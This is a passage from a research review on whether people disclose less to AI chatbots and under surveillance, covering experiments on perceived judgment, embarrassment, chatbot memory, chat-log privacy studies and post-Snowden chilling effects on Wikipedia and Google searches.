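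Participants in these experiments watched someone else's conversation and reported how willing they would be to disclose, so the results don't show that anyone disclosed less. Watching an agent may also make it seem worse than talking to it would, because spectators see only how good its response is. They miss the relief a patient can feel when someone responds to an account of a bad month.

The team also interviewed 41 people, who described judgmentalness as reaching a conclusion too quickly, without fully grasping the problem. They thought the chatbot did this because it lacked the experience to understand someone's feelings and couldn't make them feel heard. Sezgin Ayabakan, one of the researchers, told Temple University that people judge AI agents for what they cannot do and human agents for what they do.

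In TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, Raimi gave the example of "It must be difficult to feel socially isolated," which sounds hollow from a machine that has never been lonely. He wants chatbots to stop claiming to know how people feel, admit that they haven't had the experience, and offer what has helped others. The idea is reasonable, but the experiments compared different labels on the same messages, so they can't show whether new wording would help.

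### Humanlike design and embarrassment

Lagnajita Chatterjee, a marketing researcher at Worcester State University, and colleagues in Chicago also expected people to feel safe with chatbots. Sheehan's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal* reports that their nine studies consistently found the opposite. Participants who imagined looking for something embarrassing, such as haemorrhoid cream or information about sexually transmitted diseases, said they would rather use an ordinary search engine than an AI chatbot.

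Chatterjee's explanation is social presence: a smiling chatbot called Emma greets people as a person would, and a search box doesn't.

*Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, run by Jianna Jin of the University of Notre Dame and colleagues at Ohio State University. In one, people imagined buying medicine for diarrhoea or hay fever, in packages that differed only in their labels, and chose between an online pharmacy with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. More than 80 per cent of those buying diarrhoea medicine chose the chatbot, but those buying hay fever medicine showed no such preference. In another experiment, a matchmaker on a dating app asked about sensitive subjects such as body shape, and people disclosed more when the matchmaker was clearly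 a chatbot.

In *Avoiding embarrassment online*, Jin, Walker and Reczek attribute this to mind perception. *Conversations with Machines* (2021), a poster on Jin's earlier work, attributes it to the belief that chatbots are less able to feel emotions.

If that is right, anything that makes a chatbot seem more human should bring the embarrassment back. Some of Jin's experiments left it unclear whether the agent was a person. Shoppers who were more prone to embarrassment about buying haemorrhoid cream were more likely to decide that a humanlike agent was human, and so might avoid the conversation. Jin told Roddel that people treat a doubtful case as human to protect their self-image. They lose a little help if the agent is actually a machine, but they avoid unknowingly telling a stranger about their haemorrhoids.

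Jin's and Chatterjee's results are compatible because each team offered people a different alternative. Someone could prefer a search engine to a plain chatbot, a plain chatbot to Emma, and Emma to the pharmacist. Raveendhran and Foulk also warn that very humanlike AI might make people worry about judgment, though they did not vary the AI's design themselves.

In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023), 178 people, mostly aged 18 to 35 and living in or near the German-speaking countries, answered personal questions from a chatbot shown with a stylised photo of a woman, a picture of a robot, or no picture. The researchers expected the photo to inhibit people. By contrast with the previous findings, when the chatbot asked what they were most scared of, people wrote longer and more revealing answers to the version with the woman's photo than to either of the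 others.

That was only one of four open questions, and with so many comparisons, one or two differences are likely to appear by chance. Still, the difference in depth between answers to the woman and answers to the robot was fairly strong. The chatbot also asked people what they disliked most about their looks, which is probably more embarrassing to admit than a fear of spiders, and the picture made no detectable difference to those answers.

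People who saw the woman also said they had offered their seat to a stranger more often than people who saw no picture. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups probably didn't differ much in how often they had really done this. Those who saw the woman may have been trying to impress her. A human face might lead people to say more about their fears but also to exaggerate how well they behave.

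### Why the results conflict

| Study | Listeners or designs | What participants did | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Virtual interviewer with or without a supposed human operator | Answered questions about themselves | No operator |
| Raveendhran and Foulk | AI; coworker, hotline worker or fellow participant | Imagined an incident or described a real one | AI |
| So, Sussman and Yang | AI or human adviser | Mostly chose an adviser for an imagined problem | AI, if the problem was embarrassing |
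| Shi and colleagues | AI or a stranger | Gave expectations, then talked | AI on average, but neither for people who chose a human |
| Raimi and colleagues | Chatbot or mental health professional | Watched another person's conversation | Professional |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Chatbot or search engine | Imagined a search | Search engine |
| Jin and colleagues | Chatbot or human agent | Imagined shopping, answered a matchmaker | Plain chatbot |
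| Stock and colleagues | Chatbot with a woman's photo, a robot or no picture | Answered questions about themselves | Woman's photo, on one open question |

Once we allow for the search engine, the *MIS Quarterly* result most needs explaining. People may trust a mental health professional more than they trust other humans, since therapists, unlike coworkers, train to listen without scorn, and their clients often expect this. A professional listener probably helps, but seems unlikely to reverse the result without something else. The hotline worker in the bookshop study also had the job of supporting people, yet participants feared that stranger about as much as the coworker. In So's experiments, too, people with embarrassing problems avoided professional advisers.

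A difference in what "judgmental" means explains more. Raveendhran and Foulk asked about fear of scorn, meaning whether people worried that the listener had found fault with them or disapproved of what they did. Raimi's interviewees complained instead about hasty conclusions. A person can easily believe both that a chatbot won't despise them for being depressed and that it will decide after three questions that they are depressed.

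Both beliefs could have the same source. In Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot study, people rated AI's capacity for empathy, including understanding how humans feel, at 2.7 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for humans. A listener who feels nothing has no contempt for the speaker, but may not understand them either. Whether avoiding contempt or being understood matters more could depend on what the person wants. Someone who may have depression needs to be understood in a way that someone buying haemorrhoid cream from a pharmacist doesn't.

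Humanlike wording could also have made people respond less well to Raimi's chatbot, which used the same sympathetic phrases as the professional. Humanlike cues can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AI in the bookshop studies also gave the same support as the human, in a recorded male voice, and people still feared its judgment less. These cues may matter more when a machine claims to share the feelings of someone with depression.

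Letting people choose their listener doesn't explain the conflict either. Raimi's participants did not choose whether to see a chatbot or a professional, and a group with many people who prefer humans would show a smaller advantage for AI. But even the people in Shi's studies who chose a human thought humans and AI were equally nonjudgmental. A group of only such people should show no difference, whereas Raimi and colleagues found that the chatbot did worse.

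People may not do what they say they would do. Raimi's participants watched, and Chatterjee's and many of Jin's imagined, but Raveendhran and Foulk ran four studies in which people described their own bad experiences in real conversations. They counted words that expressed negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness, and found no significant difference between messages to AI and messages to humans in any of the four. In one of these studies, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but some were told it was an AI and others that it was a person. Those told it was an AI said they could express negative emotions more freely, but their messages contained about as many negative words as the other group's.

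Raveendhran and Foulk conclude that people did not systematically differ in what they shared. This goes slightly beyond what the word counts can show, because "my boss shouted at me" and "my boss shouted at me because I was drunk" could score the same for anger, though only the second contains something to be ashamed of. The incidents were also minor, so people had little to hide.

People seem to fear scorn from a machine less than scorn from a person, but it is less certain how much this changes what they disclose. The dating app and the justifications in So's third experiment suggest that it does when the subject is embarrassing, while the word counts suggest that it makes little difference when the subject is an ordinary quarrel. People may also hold back because they expect a chatbot to misunderstand them, as Raimi found. To test this, researchers could have people discuss a real and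 embarrassing problem with an AI or a professional, ask them separately about scorn and haste, and count the embarrassing facts they reveal.

### Whether models assess people

Some people confide in an assistant because they believe it can't judge them. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested part of this belief by asking language models to make decisions about people. Steigman (2026), in *Do you feel ‘judged’ by AI?*, describes the study, which covered more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about 1,000 human participants. The models and the humans decided how much to lend to a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter, how to rate a boss, and how much to donate to a charity's founder.

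The humans and the models both favoured people who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. The humans tended to form a single overall impression, while the models' decisions looked more like the sum of separate scores for each trait. The models' decisions also varied with age, religion and sometimes gender, even when every other detail was the same. Older people often did better but sometimes did worse. Dover said that these biases could be more systematic than human ones, and sometimes stronger. Decisions about the same person also differed between models, and a trait that helped someone with one model could count against them with another.

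So a language model can assess people unfairly, whether or not it feels anything about them. But Lerman and Dover's models made these assessments because the researchers asked for a decision. The study doesn't show that an assistant forms a low opinion of a user who mentions gambling while asking which credit card to pay off first, or keeps such an opinion for later.

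## Experiments on being remembered and being watched

People might feel more at ease with a chatbot that promises to forget what they say, as they do with a stranger on a train, because it couldn't hold their words against them later. Cox and colleagues tested this with 127 Americans, who each talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart, for a few minutes each time.

### A promise to forget

The chatbot introduced itself to 63 participants as the stranger who would forget and to the other 64 as the companion who would remember. On the second day, the companion's screen showed the first conversation above the new one. Both versions asked the same questions, and GPT-4o wrote short replies to the answers. The questions were about loneliness and broken relationships on one day and music, cooking and other interests on the other, in random order.

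When loneliness was the first topic, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger (5.92 out of 7) than to the companion (5.20). When they had talked about their interests the day before, comfort in discussing loneliness no longer differed detectably between the two, and people with the companion enjoyed that conversation more (5.70 versus 4.77). This fits social penetration theory, in which friends start with small things, but it also fits the "stranger on the train" idea, that people can tell a stranger about painful subjects straight away.

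Each combination of chatbot and order had only about 32 people, and the researchers made many comparisons. The chatbots also differed in more than memory. The stranger said that forgetting would help it "remain judgement free", and that promise may have relaxed people. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show whether the stranger reassured people or the companion unsettled them.

People who feel comfortable don't necessarily disclose more. When the subject was loneliness, people wrote 86 words on average to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Length is also a poor measure of disclosure. People who thought chatbots were more intelligent wrote less, perhaps because they trusted the chatbot to understand what they left out.

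One participant felt able to be honest with the stranger because "my thoughts were not collected and saved", but the researchers logged every message. The chatbot had said only that it would not remember, which the participant took to mean that nobody would keep a record. Users of ChatGPT's temporary chats could easily make the same mistake about OpenAI's records.

The chatbot's promise not to save the conversation also made some people expect sensitive questions. One participant pointed out that it then asked about nothing they would consider a secret. A button marked "temporary chat" might also make people think the chat is meant for secrets.

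### Five days with an assistant that remembers

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot started afresh each day, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile that Google's Gemini model had written from a questionnaire each person filled in before the study. Unlike in Cox's study, where the chatbot told participants whether it would remember them, people were left to notice for themselves and learned which version they had only after the study ended.

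Participants rated the version with memory as much more personalised than the version that started afresh, but they didn't report disclosing more to it. After each conversation, they rated how intimate or deep it had been, and at the end of the study they said how much they had talked about things such as their deepest feelings or what they felt guilty about. Neither measure differed detectably between the versions. Ratings of depth rose over the five days with all three versions, but the topic changed daily, which may explain some of the rise.

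The researchers also counted what people actually disclosed. They used Gemini to split each person's messages into single statements and pick out those that expressed a feeling or opinion, described a personal experience, or gave a fact about the person. "My boss fired me" would count as one disclosure, but a remark about the weather in Paris would not. People made an average of 3.34 disclosures per conversation to the chatbot with memory and 3.04 to the one that started afresh, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

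The trend over time was clearer. Disclosures rose by about 0.16 a day without memory and 0.25 a day with it, or by about 0.6 and 1.0 between the first day and the fifth. Memory may therefore have led people to disclose slightly more without feeling that they had.

This is fairly weak evidence. The analysis of the counts was exploratory, and the researchers checked Gemini's counts against human counts on only 65 short texts, all from other sources. Every disclosure also counts equally, so "I think honesty matters" counts as much as admitting an affair. The clearest increases with memory were in opinions and accounts of personal experiences, which can be very private or quite bland.

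Memory did not detectably make people regret sharing information or find the chatbot creepier. But most of the ChatGPT users Chen and colleagues interviewed were unpleasantly surprised by what it had remembered. Perhaps people find it less unsettling when a chatbot mentions yesterday's conversation while giving advice than when they discover what a system has gathered about them over months.

### How memory can draw people out

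*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) describes how memory could increase disclosure even if users have no particular beliefs about it. Suppose someone mentions in passing that their shifts are changing. In a later conversation, the assistant takes it for granted that they work shifts, and they agree and add a detail. The system stores that detail too, so the assistant can take more for granted next time.

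Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, played 300 people. Each had 24 characteristics, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult summaries of earlier conversations, and 80 with one that could not. The researchers kept the same kind of record in both cases, then had the assistant's model guess the user's characteristics from the whole record. They repeated the experiment with four different models as the assistant.

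By the end, the models correctly guessed 59.3 per cent of the characteristics from conversations with memory and 53.3 per cent from those without. The conversations with memory were shorter but revealed more, which is another reason not to measure disclosure by word count.

The simulated users' opening messages revealed about as much with memory as without it. A difference appeared only after the assistant replied, when users stated or confirmed a characteristic 18.5 per cent of the time with memory and 12.1 per cent without. When the researchers removed the assistant's references to a characteristic from its replies, later disclosure fell by about twice as much as each reference's effect on the next message would predict, which suggests that references and disclosures reinforce each other.

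Refusing to answer did not reliably protect the simulated users. In runs where they avoided stating their characteristics, uninsured users were more likely than insured ones to decline to discuss health insurance. After a refusal, the model tended to guess that the user was uninsured. These guesses exposed uninsured users and mislabelled some insured ones.

These simulations can't measure how often real people become wary when an assistant brings up something they once said, because a language model playing a user feels no embarrassment. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot study with eight people, who each had 30 conversations about their own lives. The researchers switched the assistant's memory on or off every five conversations and asked participants not to state any of eight characteristics, including their age, occupation and marital status.

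The model inferred 31 characteristics for the first time with memory on and seven with it off, and all eight participants showed the same pattern. For seven of the eight, the model correctly inferred at least one characteristic that they did not recall stating. About 80 per cent of the time, participants said nothing when the assistant mentioned or assumed something about them. These results suggest that the process happens outside simulations, but eight people are too few to estimate how large the effect is.

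A company could weaken the process by instructing its assistant not to state or assume users' characteristics unless the users raise them. In the simulations, this instruction cut correct guesses to about the level without memory, and the assistant's answers stayed nearly as good.

In these studies, believing that a chatbot will remember seems to affect people differently from talking to one that does. The belief made people less comfortable in Cox's experiment, at least at first, but memory itself may have led people to disclose more. Someone could be wary of the assistant's memory when they open the app and still tell it more because it remembers.

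### Reminders of surveillance

Users can see when an assistant remembers something, but they learn about a company's data collection indirectly, from news stories, notices and odd coincidences. Festic and colleagues tested how such reminders affect ordinary internet use. Their experiment is a careful test of the chilling effect, though it did not concern AI assistants.

In September and October 2023, the researchers sent people in German-speaking Switzerland a prompt every three days for six weeks, 19 in all. They started with 1,026 internet users aged 16 or over and analysed the 827 who completed at least 12 prompts. This group still matched the population of internet users in gender, age and education.

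Each prompt began with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. People were randomly shown either a version that mentioned data collection (a 70 per cent chance) or one that did not. For example, the version without data collection reported new abortion bans in the United States, while the version with it reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how their data might be used under such a ban.

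Participants believed the study was about reading news online. After each article they answered questions, including some about how comfortable they felt with online activities related to its topic. For searches, they also had to paste a link to what they found.

| Activity | What participants did | Effect of a reminder on the same person | People with more reminders compared with people with fewer |
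|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Rated their comfort from 1 to 5 | 0.17 points lower | No detectable difference |
| Searching | Searched and pasted a link, or said they were not comfortable searching | Odds ratio 0.87 | Less comfortable |
| Disclosing personal information | Answered a question such as whether they had had a COVID vaccine, or said they were not comfortable answering | Odds ratio 0.77 | No detectable difference |

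The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. Suppose someone agrees to search 60 per cent of the time after an ordinary article. Their odds are 60/40, or 1.5. A reminder multiplies these odds by 0.87, giving about 1.3, or 57 per cent. Someone who normally answers 90 per cent of personal questions would answer about 87 per cent after a reminder, which is roughly one more refusal in every 38 questions.

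The effect on sharing opinions was also small, at roughly 0.13 standard deviations. Women rated their comfort 0.36 points lower than men did, about twice the effect of a reminder. The researchers estimate that the effect for most people lay between a fall of 0.50 and a rise of 0.17, so a few may have become more willing to speak. Festic and colleagues suggest that such people may want to reassert a freedom they feel is under threat.

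It is less certain that feeling watched caused the drop. The articles raised people's general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. General feelings change slowly, so an article might make someone uneasy about period-tracking apps without changing how watched they feel overall. But the two versions also covered different subjects, and some people may have felt less comfortable giving an opinion about apps than about an abortion law. Festic and colleagues also dropped two of the 19 topics because the reminders hadn't raised the sense of being watched for those topics, which may make the results look slightly stronger than they were.

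### Comparing people with themselves and with each other

The effects above are within-person effects, meaning differences in the same person between days with and without a reminder. Someone who is always guarded online is guarded on both kinds of day, so their temperament can't explain the difference. A between-person effect here would mean that people who happened to receive more reminders were less comfortable overall than people who received fewer.

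The between-person results were much weaker, with a detectable difference only for searching. A person who had two more reminders out of 19 than someone else would be comfortable searching about two percentage points less often. This might suggest that reminders wear off quickly and do no lasting harm.

But the experiment was unlikely to detect a lasting effect. Everyone had a 70 per cent chance of a reminder at every prompt, so most people would receive between 11 and 15, and there was no comparison group that received none. The best estimate was that someone who always received reminders would be 0.42 points less comfortable sharing opinions than someone who never did. That is more than the effect of a single reminder, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be zero or about twice as large.

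Over six weeks, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.2 points on average, while willingness to answer personal questions fell. These changes also don't settle whether the losses add up after repeated scandals, as Büchi and colleagues suggest.

In spring 2024, the researchers discussed the results with 33 participants. Some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated chilling. This is plausible, but by then the participants knew what the study was about and had seen their own results, which may have influenced what they said.

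### Facts, stories and notices

*Is knowledge power?* (Stubenvoll and Binder, 2024) tested whether teaching people how data collection works makes them hold back, as a news story about it might. The study used the browser histories of 500 Austrian students, most of them women. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, it compared teaching facts about data collection with teaching practical skills. Neither had a significant effect on behaviour, and the group that learned facts reported less chilling over time.

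The two experiments may not conflict. Festic's articles showed people worrying about what might happen to them, whereas a lesson can make a vague fear more limited and precise. A person who learns that a website records which pages they visit may be relieved that it doesn't record everything they do.

The Austrian study may also have been too small to find an effect on behaviour. To reliably detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 900 people in each. The result is good evidence that a lesson doesn't frighten many people away from the internet, but it can't rule out a small effect like the one in Switzerland. And the students may have differed from the general public.

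Notices seem more likely than lessons to make people hold back, perhaps because people see a notice just as they are about to act, when a lesson may be weeks old. In an experiment with 540 Americans, also in Festic's review, notices about cookies and content moderation both caused negative feelings, but only the cookie notice made people hold back. The Living Library's *Sharing is Daring* summarises another experiment, which found that prominent notices and consent options can trigger "the very effects that privacy law intends to curb".

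In an experiment with 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands, the chilling effect was stronger among the Americans, and its size also depended on how advertisers collected the data. The Swiss figures are therefore at best a rough guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

### Telling users of assistants about monitoring

It is hard to find experiments in which researchers tell people that their conversations with an AI assistant are being monitored. Some participants in the SimSensei study believed a person was listening, but that is very different from believing that a company scans millions of chats and has staff read a few.

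A warning inside an assistant, such as "Staff may read this chat", might have a stronger effect than Festic's articles because it is about the person's current conversation, while an article about period-tracking apps is about other people. But Festic's participants had no particular reason to want the information they searched for. Someone with a lump in their breast badly wants an answer, and according to privacy calculus this should make them more willing to accept the risk.

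A survey of 898 Swiss internet users gives some reason to doubt that need stops people from holding back when they feel watched. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) found that people who noticed more data collection in everyday life generally reported holding back more, and that this link was no weaker among people who felt a stronger need to search, share opinions or disclose information. But a single survey can't show that noticing data collection caused anyone to hold back, and a general need to search the internet is much milder than fear about a lump.

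With a third group, Cox and colleagues could have tested how beliefs about being recorded affect what people tell an assistant. This group would have talked to the chatbot that did not remember them, after reading that the researchers would log every message, as they did for all participants. Because the chatbot's memory and questions would have been the same, any difference from the original group that used this chatbot would have come from what people believed about the record.

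## Records of what people type and search for

People don't always notice what they have disclosed to an AI assistant, so surveys miss some disclosures that the provider's logs contain. Few outside researchers can see these logs, so most outside research uses conversations that people have agreed to share.

### Chats that people agreed to share

For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They took only one conversation from each internet address so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. WildChat's creators had given free access to the models, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to let them collect and share the conversations.

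A first scan with commercial software that looks for identifiers such as names, email addresses and account numbers found at least one in over 70 per cent of the queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove them. But most of these were names of people or organisations. Many users had asked for stories, and the software can't tell a character from a real person. It also mistook bits of computer code for web addresses. So the share of people who identified themselves must be well below 70 per cent.

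Some of the identifiers belonged to other people. The software found identifiers in 48 per cent of translation requests. Users who wanted help with a reply often pasted in private emails and text messages word for word, so they could disclose a colleague's name even if they were careful about their own.

The software also missed questions that were revealing but contained no identifiers, such as one about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 label conversations that touched on any of 11 sensitive topics, including health, sex and money. Almost 15 per cent of the conversations did, and 4.1 per cent concerned health. When the researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's labels for each topic, 87 per cent were right on average. This check would catch false alarms but not disclosures that GPT-4 had missed.

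Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied whole ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported and donated in February 2026. They recruited the donors through the crowdworking site Clickworker. After dropping the least active users, they had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people. Using Llama 3.3, an open model that they ran on their own computers, they found personal health information in 21.31 per cent of the conversations.

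This is five times the WildChat figure for health, but the definition was much broader. Roughly two-thirds of these conversations contained only milder details, such as an age or job given as background to a health question, or a diet or exercise routine. About 3.4 per cent of all conversations described symptoms, and about 1.7 per cent involved stigmatised topics such as mental illness, sexual health or drug use. Llama was also instructed to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a father asking about his child's rash might be recorded as having the rash himself. Two people checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 94 per cent, but they were checking whether Llama had followed its instructions, including this assumption.

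Most users could have raised a stigmatised matter even if only 1.7 per cent of conversations touch on one. The typical donor had 75 conversations. If each had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of touching on a stigmatised matter, about 72 per cent of such donors would have raised one at least once. The real share is probably lower, because someone who discusses their depression once is likely to do so again.

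### What the saved memories contained

The exports also included 7,051 saved memories from 766 of the donors. Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, and concluded that ChatGPT had saved 95.36 per cent of them without being asked. They see this as contradicting OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's guidance had also said that ChatGPT might save details unprompted.

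The paper reports that 41 per cent of the memories contained health information, but its risk scores class 82 per cent as having no personal health data, which would leave at most 18 per cent. The lower figure seems safer, because the higher one probably includes many entries that give only someone's age or occupation.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. Some entries do read this way, including one recording that a user has a persistent dry cough. But symptoms made up 16 per cent of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4 per cent of those in memories, so they don't seem especially likely to be saved. This comparison may now be hard to repeat, because by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of memories with a summary by default, and the researchers could no longer find the entries in exported data.

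### What a model can infer from a conversation

People can also reveal things they never state. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, using simulated conversations instead of real chat logs to avoid putting anyone's privacy at risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 240 people, with profiles from a US health survey, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot. The researchers told Claude to treat personal information as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive.

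GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as their age, occupation and history of counselling. On average, it got 33 per cent of a person's facts right with its first guesses and 41 per cent when allowed three guesses per fact. The second figure is slightly inflated because one of the facts, distress level, had only three possible values.

The researchers checked whether the simulated conversations were realistic by comparing them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both gave evidence about nine of the 21 facts on average, but not the same nine. The simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86 per cent of conversations, while real clients did so in 27 per cent of sessions. Simulated users revealed their sex in 25 per cent of conversations, compared with 86 per cent of real sessions. The real clients were also talking to a counsellor,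 and may have told a chatbot different things. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can infer a lot from a short, guarded chat, but poor evidence of how much people disclose.

### Who is missing from the logs

People who guard their privacy are presumably less willing to donate their conversations to researchers. Suppose everyone chats equally often, but half of all users are guarded and mention their health in 5 per cent of conversations, while the other half are relaxed and do so in 25 per cent. The true average is 15 per cent, but if guarded people are half as likely to donate, the donated logs will show about 18 per cent.

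Other biases could work in the opposite direction. Someone might delete their most embarrassing chats before exporting the rest, or have used temporary chats for them. Zaman and Hoque's donors also had to know how to export their data, so they probably had more technical skill than most people in their countries.

Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that some people may have used WildChat to hide what they were doing from OpenAI, for example because they wanted erotic stories and feared a ban. Anyone who did so still had their words added to a public dataset. The researchers add that it's impossible to tell from the logs whether users thought they were addressing the chatbot, the company or the people collecting the data.

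Logs also can't show what people decided not to type. If the woman with the debt leaves out her gambling, her log will look just like that of someone who has never gambled. Researchers can ask about worry in a survey, but they then have to rely on people's own accounts of what they disclosed. These logs record what people disclosed, but not whether they were worried. Zaman and Hoque's donors gave their age, gender and country, but did not say who they thought could read their chats. If they had been asked, researchers could have compared what they believed with what they typed.

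### Detecting silence in a total

If enough people stop looking something up, the total number of searches for it falls, even though no individual record shows what they avoided. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from internet companies. Researchers could then compare what people looked up before and after the programme became public.

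In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, taken from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. In a separate survey, 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. Penney takes the average rating of 2.62 out of 5 as a sign that people would avoid the subjects, but it is slightly below the middle of the scale.

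The study used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In its simplest form, the expected number of views is

*a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *s*,

where *t* is the month, *D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and *s* is the number of months since the event. The starting level is *a*, and *b* is the monthly growth before the event. The sudden change is *c*, and *d* is the change in monthly growth. Comparing the averages before and after would be simpler, but could mistake a decline that had already begun for an effect of the event.

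| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% lower | Still rising, with no detectable change |
| The same without "Hamas" | Just under 25% lower | Changed from rising to falling |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% lower | Still rising |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% lower, possibly by chance | No detectable change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% lower, possibly by chance | No detectable change |

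Penney left out the article on Hamas because its views soared during the conflicts in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by 41,421 a month before June 2013. They then dropped by 693,617 and kept falling by 26,092 a month. Penney concludes that the chilling effect may have been lasting. Leaving out the Hamas article is reasonable, since the Gaza conflicts had little to do with PRISM, but the evidence for a lasting effect is fragile because it depends on that choice. With all 48 articles included, the trend did not detectably change.

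The sudden drop in views is more robust, as it appears whether or not the Hamas article is included. Part of it must have another cause, since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views in the same month. Penney subtracts this and attributes the remaining drop, roughly 10 percentage points, to surveillance.

### Other explanations for the fall

An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of an event from the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism. If so, the figures were unusually high just before the revelations and would have fallen anyway. June is also when many students stop writing essays, and the data include only one earlier June for comparison.

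Comparison groups help rule out other explanations only if the same outside events affect them. The bombing would have drawn fewer readers to articles about bridges and power cuts than to articles about terrorism, so the steady traffic to the infrastructure articles doesn't rule it out as an explanation. The articles on domestic security are a closer match, and their drop of 19 per cent is close to the 26 per cent drop in the 30 terrorism articles that Penney considered most sensitive. When Penney corrected for each month's tendency to resemble the one before, the gap widened, with drops of 7 per cent for domestic security and 25 per cent for terrorism. That supports the chilling explanation, but Penney fitted a separate model to each group, and a direct test of the difference would be more convincing.

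Page views also don't show who was reading or where they lived. Someone who avoided Wikipedia may still have read about dirty bombs elsewhere.

### Google searches after the revelations

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already done a similar study of Google searches, which by 2017 covered 41 countries. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) gives Tucker's account of the early results. In the United States, searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5 per cent. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms, such as embarrassing illnesses, also fell, although the NSA was presumably not interested in them.

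The headlines went further. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and pointed out that searches in some other categories had fallen by a similar amount, which suggests that something besides fear of the government was involved.

Google's data make this hard to settle because Google publishes a term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. If total searches grow by 5 per cent while searches for a term stay constant, the term's share falls by almost 5 per cent even though nobody has held back. Comparing sensitive terms with ordinary ones solves this problem only if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. IZA World of Labor, an economics reference site, adds that Google doesn't describe its method well enough and can't always tell where a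 search came from, and that a keyword's significance can change over time. Tucker also acknowledged that the data could not show whether people had switched to another search engine.

A fall of 5 per cent is compatible with what people said about their own searching. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 17 per cent of Americans who knew about the surveillance programmes, or about 15 per cent of all adults, said they had changed how they used search engines. If these people had searched for sensitive terms as often as everyone else and then cut such searches by a third, the total would have fallen by 5 per cent. The Swiss experiment by Festic and colleagues also found a small effect on searching.

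Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, argue that the internet has made surveillance much easier to study empirically. In a later article, they call it "well established empirically" that surveillance has chilling effects. The evidence, including the Swiss experiment, makes a good case that such effects exist, but their size and duration are much less certain. Penney describes a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides who is using it. The study found that people did more to protect their privacy after June 2013, but that the increase soon faded. This doesn't contradict Penney's result, because people may lose interest in privacy tools and still avoid certain topics, but it does make a permanent change seem less likely.

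### What a study of assistants would need

The same method would work for AI assistants. There have been sudden privacy scares about them too, such as the 2025 court order to keep deleted chats and the discovery that search engines were listing shared chats. If such news makes people hold back, the number of conversations about sexual health or debt should fall relative to the number about recipes.

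To test this, researchers would need daily counts of conversations by topic and country, including temporary and deleted chats, for at least a year on each side of the event. A provider could produce these without showing anyone the text. It would have to use the same classifier for the whole period, because changing classifiers could create an apparent drop. Researchers would also need the release dates of new models and features, which change what people use an assistant for. And because assistants have gained users so quickly, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time. Otherwise, an influx of students with homework questions would lower the share of conversations about health even if existing users discussed it as often as before.

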